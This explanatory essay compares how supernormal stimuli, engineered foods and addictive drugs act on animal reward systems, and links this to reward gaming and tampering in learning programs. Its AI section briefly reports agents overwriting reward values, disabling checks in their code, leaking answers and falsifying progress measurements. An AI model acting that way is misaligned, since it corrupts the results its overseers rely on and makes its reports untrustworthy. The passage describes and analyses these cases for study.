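# Supernormal Stimuli, Drugs and Electrodes: Where Exploiting a Reward's Causes Ends and Bypassing Its Signal Begins

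## What is a reward signal, and at which points can something act on it?

A reward signal is an event inside an animal or a learning program that strengthens the behaviour just before it. In mammals, the best-studied example is a short burst of activity in midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger between nerve cells. In a computer program that learns by trial and error, the signal is a number. The signal makes a rat that finds food behind a door, or a program that scores a point in a video game, more likely to repeat what it did.

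Animals evolved such signals because the signals rose with things that helped their ancestors survive and breed, such as food and mates. But a reward signal can also rise when no such benefit follows. Artificial sweeteners taste like sugar but provide almost no energy. Cocaine raises dopamine without any food, and so does an electric current through a wire in the right part of the brain.

These cases act on the reward system at different points, though people often lump them together as "hijacking" the brain. Some exploit the causes of reward by supplying what the system responds to, and the system then works as it always does. Others bypass those causes by acting on the machinery further along, so that the signal rises whether or not its usual causes are present. To judge whether this distinction holds up, one needs to know the steps by which a piece of fruit leads to a habit.

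### From a ripe fig to a habit

Suppose a monkey finds a ripe fig. The energy in the fig is the fitness benefit, because it helps the monkey survive and reproduce. The monkey cannot measure energy at the first bite, but it can taste sweetness, and in the foods its ancestors ate, sweetness usually came with energy. Sweetness is therefore a proxy cue, meaning a detectable feature that accompanied a fitness benefit in the past.

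The next stage is a detector. On the tongue, this is the sweet taste receptor, a pair of joined proteins on the surface of taste cells. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, imaged its structure with and without sweeteners. One of the proteins has a cleft between two lobes. When a sweet molecule binds there, the cleft closes, the two proteins shift against each other, and the taste cell passes on a signal. Nerves carry the signal to the brainstem and then to other regions, including the midbrain.

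The dopamine burst that follows is quick. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reviews recordings in which 75 to 80% of dopamine cells responded to unexpected food or drink within a tenth of a second, and for less than a fifth of a second. The dopamine reaches the striatum, a region that helps to select actions, and changes the strength of connections between nerve cells there. This makes the monkey more likely to climb that tree the next time it sees it.

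There is a receptor for sweetness but none for reward, as Schultz (2015) pointed out in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*. The brain has to put the reward signal together from what the ordinary senses provide. So the signal always depends on cues that stand in for the benefit, and either can occur without the other.

The body has a second set of sugar detectors in the gut. Mice that lack sweet taste receptors still develop a strong preference for sugar, according to *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, because a pathway from the intestine to the brain responds to it. The signal travels along the vagus nerve. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that when researchers silenced this route, mice no longer learned to prefer sugar but kept their inborn attraction to sweetness. Most of this evidence comes from rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*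 cautions that it does not show that the same mechanisms govern children's food choices.

*A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* (Lowenstein and Velazquez-Ulloa, 2018) describes a similar chain in a much simpler animal, the fruit fly. Taste cells on the fly's legs and mouthparts detect sugar, cells that release a chemical called octopamine relay the signal, and dopamine cells pass it to the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory. A fly that meets an odour together with sugar later moves towards the odour. Researchers can produce an attractive memory of the odour without sugar by switching on a small group of dopamine cells while a hungry fly smells it. Each link in the chain depends only on the link before it, so starting the chain artificially partway along has the same effect as starting it with a real reward.

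### The same chain in a program

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid where a program pushes rocks and diamonds by moving into them. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The designer wants diamonds delivered, and their delivery takes the place of the fitness benefit. A piece of code, the detector, reads the grid and passes the counts to the rule that calculates the reward. A simple learning program starts with random moves. When a series of moves puts a diamond in the goal area, the reward rises, and the program adjusts its estimates so that it makes those moves more often.

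### The reward prediction error

The more unexpected a reward is, the more an animal learns from it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces this idea to Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the 1960s. Kamin first trained the rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue. The outcome followed the second cue just as reliably, but the rats learned nothing about that cue because the first one already predicted the outcome.

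Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a model in 1972. Schultz, in *Neuronal reward mechanisms underlying reinforcement learning*, writes its core as two short equations:

reward prediction error = λ − V

new V = V + α(λ − V)

Here λ is the reward received, V is the reward predicted, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each error moves the prediction. Take a mouse that hears a tone and then gets a drop of sugar water worth 10 units, with α at 0.5:

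| Trial | Reward received (λ) | Reward predicted (V) | Prediction error (λ − V) | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.75 | +1.25 | 9.375 |

The amount of sugar stays the same, and the error halves with each trial. If no sugar comes on the fifth trial, the error is −9.375 and the prediction drops to about 4.7.

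The firing of dopamine cells follows much the same pattern as the error column. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55 to 80% of the dopamine cells they recorded in macaques fired more for an unexpected reward, did not change their firing for a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. With training, the burst moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it. Temporal difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed for machines in the 1980s, accounts for timing by computing the error from moment to moment instead of once per trial.

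A match of this kind could still be a coincidence of timing. Dudhabhate and Costa therefore give weight to a later experiment, in which Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine cells in rats during a version of Kamin's procedure. The rats now learned about the cue that they would otherwise have ignored. (Strictly, the dopamine burst corresponds to the error, while the program's reward number corresponds to λ, from which the program subtracts its prediction. Both count as reward signals, since a rise in either strengthens what came before.)

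The worked example simplifies a good deal. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice with a tone and sugar water, leaving either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. The mice with the short gap needed about 94 trials to learn and those with the long gap about 9, so total training time was about the same. This means α is not constant. How much a mouse learns from one reward grows in proportion to the time since the last one. The researchers favour a different model, in which a reward triggers learning about which cues came before it. Some dopamine cells also do not follow the formula at all, and dopamine takes part in learning that involves no reward. Researchers dispute what the burst encodes, but there is much less doubt that it can strengthen the behaviour before it, and the distinction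 between exploiting and bypassing depends only on that effect.

### Where a food, a sweetener, an electrode and a drug each act

| Link | Monkey and fig | Program and diamonds | What can act here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness benefit | Energy | Diamonds delivered, as the designer wants | |
| Proxy cue | Sweetness | Whatever counts as a diamond in the goal area | Oversweet food |
| Detector | Receptors on the tongue, sensors in the gut | Code that reads the grid | Sweetener (on the tongue) |
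| Transmission | Nerves to the dopamine cells | Count passes to the reward rule | Electrode |
| Reward signal | Dopamine burst | Reward number | Cocaine |
| Change in learning | Altered connections in the striatum | Updated estimates | |
| Later behaviour | Climbs the tree again | Pushes diamonds more often | |

An oversweet food, such as a fizzy drink, alters only the cue. It is sweeter than a fig, but the receptor, the nerves and the dopamine cells respond to it in the ordinary way. It also provides energy, perhaps more than the drinker needs.

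Sucralose, a sugar molecule with chlorine added, tastes sweet but provides no energy. It fits the cleft in the tongue's sweet receptor where, according to *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors*, most natural sweeteners bind. The gut pathway does not respond to it. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports that sugar raises dopamine in the striatum after an animal swallows it, but sweeteners do not. When the researchers used light to switch on a group of cells deep in the brain while animals drank sucralose, dopamine rose and the animals came to prefer sucralose to sugar. The sweetener exploited a detector on the tongue, while the light replaced a signal that would normally come from the gut.

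Current from an electrode makes nerve fibres and cells fire directly, without a detector. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to deliver this current to their own brains. Cocaine acts after cells have released dopamine. A transporter protein normally pumps the dopamine back into the cell, but cocaine blocks the transporter, so the dopamine builds up and lingers.

By the definitions above, the food and the sweetener exploit the causes of reward, while the electrode and cocaine bypass them. Not everyone would accept that this difference matters much. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of 'pesticides'*, point out that sugar and drugs are both small molecules that bind to receptors and activate the dopamine system, and ask on what grounds neurobiologists call one reward normal and the other abnormal. Dopamine levels alone cannot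 answer that question. One possible answer is that sugar and cocaine act at different points in the chain, since sugar binds to a detector for something in the outside world, whereas cocaine binds to part of the machinery that carries the signal.

### Two kinds of selection

Two processes have shaped the monkey at its fig tree. Natural selection built its reward circuit because ancestors that found sweet things rewarding left more offspring. Reinforcement then made climbing this tree more frequent during the monkey's own life, because climbing it led to a reward signal. *Selection by consequences* (Skinner, 1984) treats these as two forms of one causal process, in which the consequences of past behaviour explain present behaviour. The two usually favour the same behaviour, but reinforcement will also strengthen a rat's lever pressing for electrical brain stimulation, even though the pressing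 does nothing to help the rat survive or reproduce.

Computer models make the relation between reward and fitness more exact. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts a reward function as aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness. Evolution moves towards this alignment slowly and may never settle, because other evolving agents keep changing which behaviour increases fitness. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes work by Satinder Singh and colleagues, who searched through possible reward functions for simulated agents and found that a useful one can differ from the fitness measure. This makes sense for animals, because a monkey's offspring come too late to teach it which fruit to pick, while it can taste sweetness at the first bite. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning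 under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that an engineer provides the reward function for artificial learners, as evolution does for animals.

None of this requires the learner to represent what reward is. A simple program for the diamond task can keep a table that holds, for each position and move, an estimate of the reward to come. These estimates are its V. The table has no entry for the reward rule or for the place in memory where the reward number is stored. Such a program is a non-modelling learner, meaning that reward shapes its behaviour although it does not represent the process that produces the reward.

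If one available move overwrites the reward number with a large value and the program stumbles on it, the update will strengthen that move just as it strengthens pushing a diamond. The program doesn't need a plan for this to happen. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), trained agents took up an available tampering action, and it displaced their task. Many animals can also learn without reward, as rats do when they learn the layout of a place by exploring it, but a learner doesn't need that ability to end up tampering with its reward.

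### Gaming and tampering

AI researchers draw a similar distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering. Gaming means exploiting a flaw in what the reward rule rewards, while tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. If the grid's designer rewarded each arrival of a diamond in the goal area, the program could game the rule by pushing one diamond in and out indefinitely. Overwriting the reward number would be tampering. Everitt and colleagues, who use causal diagrams to analyse tampering, exclude gaming from their definition but include corrupting the information that the reward rule receives. Their term can therefore cover interference slightly earlier in the chain than bypassing does.

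At the time, they thought that most learning programs weren't capable of serious tampering. That has changed. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites cases in which AI agents disabled checks in their code, leaked the answers or falsified measurements of their own progress.

The boundary between exploiting a reward's causes and bypassing its signal matters because the two need different repairs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from learning environments that contain bugs or leave rules unstated, though the two categories overlap. The usual remedy is to change what earns a flawed reward, or to close the loopholes in a faulty environment. Similarly, when a learner exploits the causes of its reward, the fault lies in what the system rewards, so guarding the signal more closely would not help. When something bypasses those causes, the fault lies in the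 signal's security, and even a flawless reward rule would make no difference because the signal no longer depends on it.

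## How do supernormal stimuli and engineered foods exploit a reward system that works as built?

Almost two decades before Olds and Milner put electrodes into rats, biologists were exploiting animals' detectors with painted models. Niko Tinbergen, the best known of them, describes the method in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948). He worked with the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in spring and defend territories. When he placed model fish in these territories, the males attacked crude models with a red belly and mostly ignored lifelike ones without it.

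Tinbergen concluded that inborn behaviour responds to only a few features of a situation. He called these features sign stimuli, and they are proxy cues in the sense used above. If an animal responds to only a few features, an experimenter can supply more of them than the animal would find in nature.

### Dummy eggs

A gull will roll an egg that is outside its nest back in, and it will do the same with a dummy egg. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, used this habit to find out which features of an egg gulls respond to. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about 200 fake eggs and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling.

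*The Herring Gull and its Egg* (Baerends and Drent, 1982) reports that gulls retrieved larger egg models more readily, across a range from half to twice the length of a real egg. They also preferred green models to brown ones, although brown is closer to the eggs' usual colour, and favoured speckles that were more numerous, smaller and darker. These effects added up, and the gulls preferred a green, densely speckled dummy one and a half times normal size to real eggs. Such a dummy is a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

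Popular accounts tend to simplify this work. Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli* describes birds that laid small, pale blue eggs but preferred to sit on giant, bright blue dummies with black polka dots. The preference for blue doesn't generalise to herring gulls, which ranked it fourth out of five colours. The gulls also had a weaker tendency to prefer eggs of normal size, which Baerends and Drent attribute to fear of the largest dummies. So exaggeration can trigger a competing response, and the animal's behaviour reflects both.

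### Red patches and red rods

Under natural conditions, herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a red patch on their parent's yellow bill, which the parent answers by regurgitating. In the closely related yellow-legged gull, according to *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*, the number of pecks and the rate of feeding are highly correlated.

Tinbergen tested the patch by showing chicks cardboard heads with patches of different colours. In his original data, the chicks pecked most at a black patch, although textbooks often cite the experiment as showing that they prefer red. Machteld (2013), a former student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts how ten Cate came across Tinbergen's old data sheets and found that they differed from the published results. Tinbergen attributed the result for black to a flaw in his method, since he had shown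 the red-patched model more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures. His descriptions of the experiment then departed further from the data with each publication.

Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it was not the favourite, because the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately, but when they showed all the models equally often, red was the favourite. Tinbergen's hunch about the chicks was right, but he never carried out the experiment he later described.

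Real gull parents have a red patch on a yellow bill, so that pattern is a normal stimulus. In 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck found that chicks pecked most at a supernormal one, a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looks very little like a gull. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with 31 chicks from an incubator, which were about a day old on average and had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds, the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average and a flat model of a gull's head 17.1 times. The rod drew about 27% more pecks, a clear but modest effect.

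It is less clear why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a crouching chick first sees its parent's bill from below, where the patch looks long and thin. But when Ross-Smith tested a model of the bill seen from that angle, it drew only 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary head. Another idea is that the rod resembles a worm. In feeding tests, chicks chose items that were striped, red or thin, like the rod. Earlier researchers had also noticed that chicks peep at model heads but stay fairly quiet while pecking at rods, as if the rod were food and not a parent. The evidence also doesn't rule out that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system is wired.

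These experiments counted pecks and retrieved eggs, and none measured a reward signal. A chick pecks before any food has had a chance to reinforce pecking, so the rod may trigger an inborn response without being rewarding at all. The experiments do show that an artificial object can elicit a stronger response from an intact animal than the natural object does.

Learning also alters these responses from early on. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports a cross-fostering experiment in which chicks raised by foster mothers with a large red spot pecked more. Likewise, adult gulls that had incubated an unusual dummy egg later preferred to retrieve that kind, unless this conflicted with a strong inborn preference.

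### Why a preference can overshoot

Some animals prefer stimuli more extreme than any they normally encounter. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a preference open-ended if the response shows no decrease within the range tested. John Staddon offered an evolutionary explanation in a 1975 paper, *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*. If undersized eggs rarely hatch, gulls that prefer them will leave fewer offspring, and selection will remove the preference. But a gull that would prefer an egg twice the normal size loses nothing by it, because it never encounters one, so selection sets no upper limit on the preference.

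Mistakes that differ in how much harm they do can have a similar effect even when large values do occur. If choosing something slightly too small is dangerous and choosing something slightly too large is merely inconvenient, it is safer for an animal to lean towards larger things. This rule fails only if someone offers the animal something far outside the usual range.

*Neolamprologus multifasciatus*, a small cichlid from Lake Tanganyika, shelters from predators and lays its eggs in empty snail shells. To measure which shells the fish prefer, Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, scanned a natural shell and printed plastic replicas, varying one attribute at a time. They divided 80 fish among four tests. In the size test, each fish had 20 hours to choose among seven shells, ranging from three standard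 deviations below the natural average size to three above it. Most fish took this test four times.

The most preferred size was, on average, 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. For shell length alone it was 2.1, and for entrance width, where the preference was much weaker, it was 1.4. Bose and colleagues suggest that length could matter because a fish in a longer shell can retreat further from a predator, and they report seeing predators pull fish out of their shells.

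These fish were still choosing among shells of natural size, however. The average shell in the researchers' sample was 43.2 mm long with a standard deviation of 5.8 mm, so a shell three standard deviations longer than average measures 60.6 mm. The longest of the 113 natural shells measured 60 mm. The researchers therefore leave the formal test of supernormal stimuli to later work with larger replicas. The fish's preference was still strong at the upper end of the natural range, as Staddon's argument predicts. This doesn't show that the fish would choose badly, since a very large shell may well be a very good one.

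### Peak shift

An animal can also learn to prefer an exaggerated version of a rewarded stimulus. If it learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one does not, it may respond most strongly to a third, which differs from the unrewarded stimulus in the same way as the rewarded one but to a greater degree. Psychologists call this peak shift.

A standard explanation, which goes back to Kenneth Spence in the 1930s, needs only subtraction. Suppose a bird learns that berries 10 mm across are sweet and that berries 8 mm across are not. Its attraction to the 10 mm berry spreads to berries of similar size, and so does its avoidance of the 8 mm berry. The response to any berry is the attraction minus the avoidance. With made-up numbers:

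| Berry size | Attraction (from the 10 mm berry) | Avoidance (from the 8 mm berry) | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 mm | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 mm | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 12 mm | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 14 mm | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 mm | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bird responds most to the 12 mm berry, which it has never tasted. That berry is slightly different from the good 10 mm berry, but it is much less like the bad 8 mm berry than the 10 mm one is. If the bird had never encountered the 8 mm berry, it would have responded most to the 10 mm one.

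Real animals don't always show the effect so clearly. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, trained bumblebees on artificial flowers, one colour with sugar water and another with plain water. They then offered the bees six colours along a scale from green to blue, all without sugar. The bees visited the rewarded colour about as often as the next colour along, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Strang and Muth call this weak peak shift. By Lindsay and colleagues' definitions, it is close to an area shift, in which the peak stays in place but more responses fall on one side of it.

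Peak shift can't explain the responses of the day-old chicks, which had no experience of good and bad bills. Its overshoot is also limited, as the falling numbers at the bottom of the table show, whereas the cichlids' preference had not begun to fall at the largest sizes offered. Peak shift and supernormal responses may still be related. Ross-Smith notes that some researchers regard them as essentially the same thing, one learned and the other inherited. Staddon drew the same parallel, comparing the effect of selection against undersized eggs over generations to that of a few trials with the unrewarded berry.

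### From dummy eggs to milkshakes

Barrett extends the idea to humans, counting sugary drinks and French fries among the supernormal stimuli that people make for themselves. This is plausible because sweetness and fat both went with energy in ancestral diets, and manufacturers can now make foods with far more of either than a fig or a piece of game. But the comparison is only a hypothesis until someone shows which features of a food drive eating, and how.

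One way engineered foods may exploit the reward system is by combining fat and carbohydrate. Chocolate, doughnuts and crisps are rich in both, but few natural foods are (milk is an exception). In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*, Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures of familiar snacks during a brain scan and had them bid money for each one. The snacks were high in fat, carbohydrate or both, and were matched for calories and for how much people liked them. People bid more for the snacks high in both, which also drew a stronger response in parts of the brain that handle reward, including the striatum.

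Since people liked all three kinds of snack about equally, taste alone doesn't easily explain the higher bids. The gut is a likely source. Molly McDougle and colleagues (2024), in *Separate gut-brain circuits for fat and sugar reinforcement combine to promote overeating*, found that mice have separate sets of vagus nerve cells for fat and for sugar. Activating both together released more dopamine in the striatum than activating either alone, even with calories held equal, and the mice ate more. Like the effect of the green, speckled, oversized egg, this one comes from combining cues that each have some effect separately.

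### Do people overeat engineered food?

Ultra-processed foods, such as packaged snacks, soft drinks and many ready meals, are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives. The best-known experiment on them is *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), by Kevin Hall and colleagues. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and a minimally processed one for the other two, in random order. The meals offered were matched for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much or as little as they wanted.

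Participants ate about 500 kilocalories more a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg on average, while on the other diet they lost 0.9 kg. This is strong evidence of cause and effect, though the trial was small and short.

The study is weaker evidence that the food was a supernormal stimulus. Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which would be surprising if the ultra-processed meals simply gave a bigger burst of reward. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had more calories per gram because the researchers had to put much of the added fibre into drinks. People may therefore have taken in more energy before feeling full. In that case, an intact system would still be responding to food it did not evolve with, but people would have overeaten because fullness came too late, not because the food exaggerated a cue.

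Later studies also suggest that "ultra-processed" is too broad a category to explain these foods' effects. Samuel Dicken and colleagues (2025) gave 55 adults in England a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each, with both following official healthy-eating guidance. People lost about 2% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. In an online study, Peter Rogers and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate how pleasant a range of foods were and how much they wanted to eat them. Foods with a more equal balance of fat and carbohydrate or a more intense taste scored higher on both, but more processed foods did not. Detectors can respond to specific features like taste intensity and the balance of fat and carbohydrate, but not to processing itself.

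### Does the food raise dopamine unusually far?

In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, Valerie Darcey and colleagues (2025) found no significant dopamine response in the striatum, on average, when fifty healthy adults drank a milkshake high in fat and sugar. Individual responses varied widely and had no significant relation to body fat. The study tested the common claim that such foods flood the brain with dopamine as drugs do, and it used the same method that researchers use to measure dopamine responses to addictive drugs. In this method, a radioactive tracer competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so a rise in dopamine lowers the tracer's signal.

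Despite this null result, the milkshake may still have affected dopamine. The scan averages over many minutes, while the bursts described earlier last a fraction of a second. A milkshake that tastes just as expected should also produce little prediction error. An earlier, smaller study by Sharmili Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues (2019) did detect dopamine release after a milkshake, first in response to the taste and again after the drink had reached the gut. Darcey's result does count against a large, sustained rise like the one many addictive drugs produce. If engineered food strongly influences behaviour, it probably does so without an extreme dopamine response.

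### Inborn responses and learned preferences

Much of that hold may come from learning. Newborns like sweetness without any training, but the flavour of a particular brand of biscuit, its packet and the shop that sells it become attractive because they have come before sugar and fat. The bidding experiment depended on this kind of learning, because the people in the scanner saw only pictures and no detector on the tongue or in the gut was responding to food at that moment.

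Thanarajah and colleagues (2023), in *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing in humans*, studied how the learned part develops. For eight weeks, people of normal weight added a small daily snack to their usual diet, either high in fat and sugar or low in both. Those who ate the rich snack came to like low-fat food less, and their brains responded more strongly to a milkshake, although they gained no more weight than the others. These changes came about through the ordinary route of tasting, digesting and learning.

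For this reason, a learned craving for biscuits still counts as exploiting the causes of reward. The packet is a cue for the biscuit, and the biscuit's value depends on signals from detectors in the mouth and gut. If a manufacturer removed the sugar and fat, the craving should fade as the prediction errors turned negative.

### What has gone wrong, and where

The animal's machinery works normally in all of these cases. The gull's visual system responds to size and speckles, and the eater's receptors respond to sugar, as they did in their ancestors. The link between the cue and the benefit has changed, and it can break at different points. A dummy egg has every feature the gull responds to but will never produce a chick, much as a sweetener never delivers energy. A sugary fizzy drink does deliver energy, but the link fails one step later, because more energy no longer helps a person who already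 has plenty. The same drink would be as good for a starving person as its taste suggests, with no change to the reward system.

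## How do addictive drugs create a reward signal, and which steps do they skip?

Cocaine reaches the brain through the blood, so it doesn't need a detector on the tongue or in the gut, and unlike a sugary drink, it provides no calories. Volkow, Michaelides and Baler (2019), in *The Neuroscience of Drug Reward and Addiction*, report that every drug with addictive potential raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum at the centre of the reward circuit. The drugs do this by different routes, and some skip more steps than others.

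### Where each drug enters the chain

Opioids such as morphine, heroin and fentanyl act on cells one step before the dopamine cells. These neighbouring cells normally release GABA, a chemical messenger that inhibits the dopamine cells. Opioids make the neighbouring cells less active by binding to receptors that evolved to respond to the body's own opioids. With less inhibition, the dopamine cells fire more. Opioids also act directly on cells in the accumbens, after the dopamine step.

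Nicotine excites the dopamine cells directly. It binds to their receptors for acetylcholine, another of the brain's messengers, and has much the same effect as a signal from another nerve cell. It also affects neighbouring cells that adjust how much the dopamine cells fire.

Amphetamine empties the small packets where these cells store dopamine and reverses the transporter that normally pumps it back in. Dopamine then leaks out even if the cell isn't firing.

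Cocaine blocks the same transporter but doesn't reverse it, so dopamine builds up only if the cell releases it. Dopamine cells fire between one and eight times a second even when nothing is happening, so cocaine can create an artificial signal as well as amplify a natural one.

| Drug | What it acts on | Link of the chain | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | Cells that inhibit the dopamine cells | Transmission | Cue, detector, nerve signal from the detector |
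| Nicotine | Receptors on the dopamine cells | Transmission | Cue, detector, nerve signal from the detector |
| Amphetamine | Dopamine stores and the transporter | Reward signal | All of these, and the firing of the dopamine cell |
| Cocaine | The transporter | Reward signal | Cue, detector, nerve signal from the detector, but not firing |

All four drugs therefore bypass the signal's usual causes, and they also skip a check on the body's needs. Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, and *Parallels and Overlap* (Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman, 2018) reviews evidence that hunger, thirst and similar states strongly influence the dopamine cells. The body has no comparable need for cocaine, at least before regular use has produced withdrawal.

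Dopamine isn't the only way drugs produce reward. Volkow and colleagues cite experiments in which mice that could not make dopamine still came to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, apparently because of another chemical messenger, serotonin. Other work suggests that the opioid receptor is essential to the rewarding effects of heroin, alcohol, cocaine and nicotine. A drug's effect on dopamine is therefore an incomplete measure of its effect on reward.

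### How much dopamine do food and drugs release?

The most familiar figures come from microdialysis, a method in which researchers run fluid through a fine probe in an animal's brain and measure the dopamine that seeps into it. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse has long circulated charts of such results in rats, many of them from Gaetano Di Chiara's laboratory in Italy. In these charts, dopamine in the accumbens peaks at roughly the following levels, where 100% is the level before the food or drug:

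| Reward | Approximate peak |
|---|---|
| Food | 150% |
| Morphine, nicotine | 200 to 250% |
| Cocaine | 350% |
| Amphetamine | 1,000% |

These figures can't be used to rank how strongly each reward acts on the brain, because each drug figure depends on the dose. There is no obvious way to decide which dose of amphetamine is equivalent to one meal.

Microdialysis is also slow. A typical sample collects dopamine over several minutes, so brief bursts largely average out. A half-second burst that raised dopamine tenfold would raise the average of a ten-minute sample by less than 1%. A drug that doubled dopamine for the whole ten minutes would raise that average by 100%, although its peak would be only a fifth as high.

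Other methods have different limitations. Voltammetry, which measures tiny electric currents at a probe, can track dopamine many times a second. But it records changes, not the baseline level, so its results don't convert into percentages like those above. In the human tracer scans described earlier, a 10% fall in the signal doesn't mean a 10% rise in dopamine.

The figures also depend on the user's history. Volkow and colleagues report that the same drug raises dopamine less in people with an addiction than in others, which is evidence against the idea that addiction simply comes from a larger surge.

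Stimulants probably do differ from food in how long they raise dopamine. Dopamine acts on two main types of receptor, D1 and D2. D2 receptors respond to the low level that steady firing maintains, while D1 receptors need the higher level that a burst produces. Cocaine can keep dopamine high enough to activate both types for much longer than a natural burst does.

### An error that expectation cannot cancel

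In the example of the mouse and the sugar water, the prediction error shrank as the prediction rose to match the reward. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish asked what would happen if a drug itself produced part of the dopamine signal, whatever the animal expected. If dopamine carries the prediction error, each dose would act like a better-than-expected reward, even after thousands of doses.

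Redish's model adds a term D for the drug's own contribution. If the reward comes at once and nothing of value follows it, the model reduces to:

food: prediction error = λ − V

drug: prediction error = whichever is larger, λ − V + D or D

new V = V + α × prediction error

As before, λ is the reward received, V is the prediction and α is the learning rate. The table compares a food and a drug that are both worth 10 units, with α at 0.5 and D at 1:

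| Trial | Food: error | Food: new prediction | Drug: error | Drug: new prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 2.75 | 9.63 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 1.38 | 10.31 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 1 | 10.81 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 9.84 | 1 | 11.31 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 9.92 | 1 | 11.81 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 9.96 | 1 | 12.31 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 9.98 | 1 | 12.81 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 9.99 | 1 | 13.31 |

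The two rewards have similar values for the first few trials. After that, the food's value levels off at 10, but the drug's value keeps rising by half a unit per dose and would reach about 58 by the hundredth dose.

This growth depends on the rule that the error can never fall below D. Without that rule, if the drug just added D to the error, the error would reach zero once the prediction reached 11, and the drug would be a slightly better reward than the food. So in the model, expectation cannot offset the drug's share of the dopamine. Experiments are needed to determine whether this is true of real brains.

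The drug's extra term was much smaller in Redish's own simulations, at 0.025 compared with an ordinary reward of 1. A simulated user therefore started taking the drug for its ordinary reward and became compulsive only gradually. The user would still give up the drug for a large enough alternative reward, but became less likely to do so with more experience of the drug. Raising the cost reduced drug-taking only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

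Redish considered it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value really grows without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. In a version of the model where each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, the values stayed finite and the behaviour was similar.

### Tests of the model

With training, the dopamine surge for a natural reward moves from the reward to its cue. Under the model, a drug should instead produce two surges, one at the cue and another at the drug. Redish (2021) reports in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that Brandon Aragona and colleagues found both in 2009, but in different parts of the accumbens. The drug raised dopamine in the outer part, the shell, while the cue raised it in the core. The drug does keep producing dopamine after the animal has learned to expect it, but the two surges are not the single combined signal in the equation.

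A second prediction of Redish's model is that further doses should always make the drug more valuable. Katherine Marks and colleagues tested this in 2010 by training rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removing one lever and reducing the dose from the other. The remaining lever should gain value under Redish's model, because even a small dose adds to it, but lose value if rats compare each dose with what they expected. The results did not fit Redish's model.

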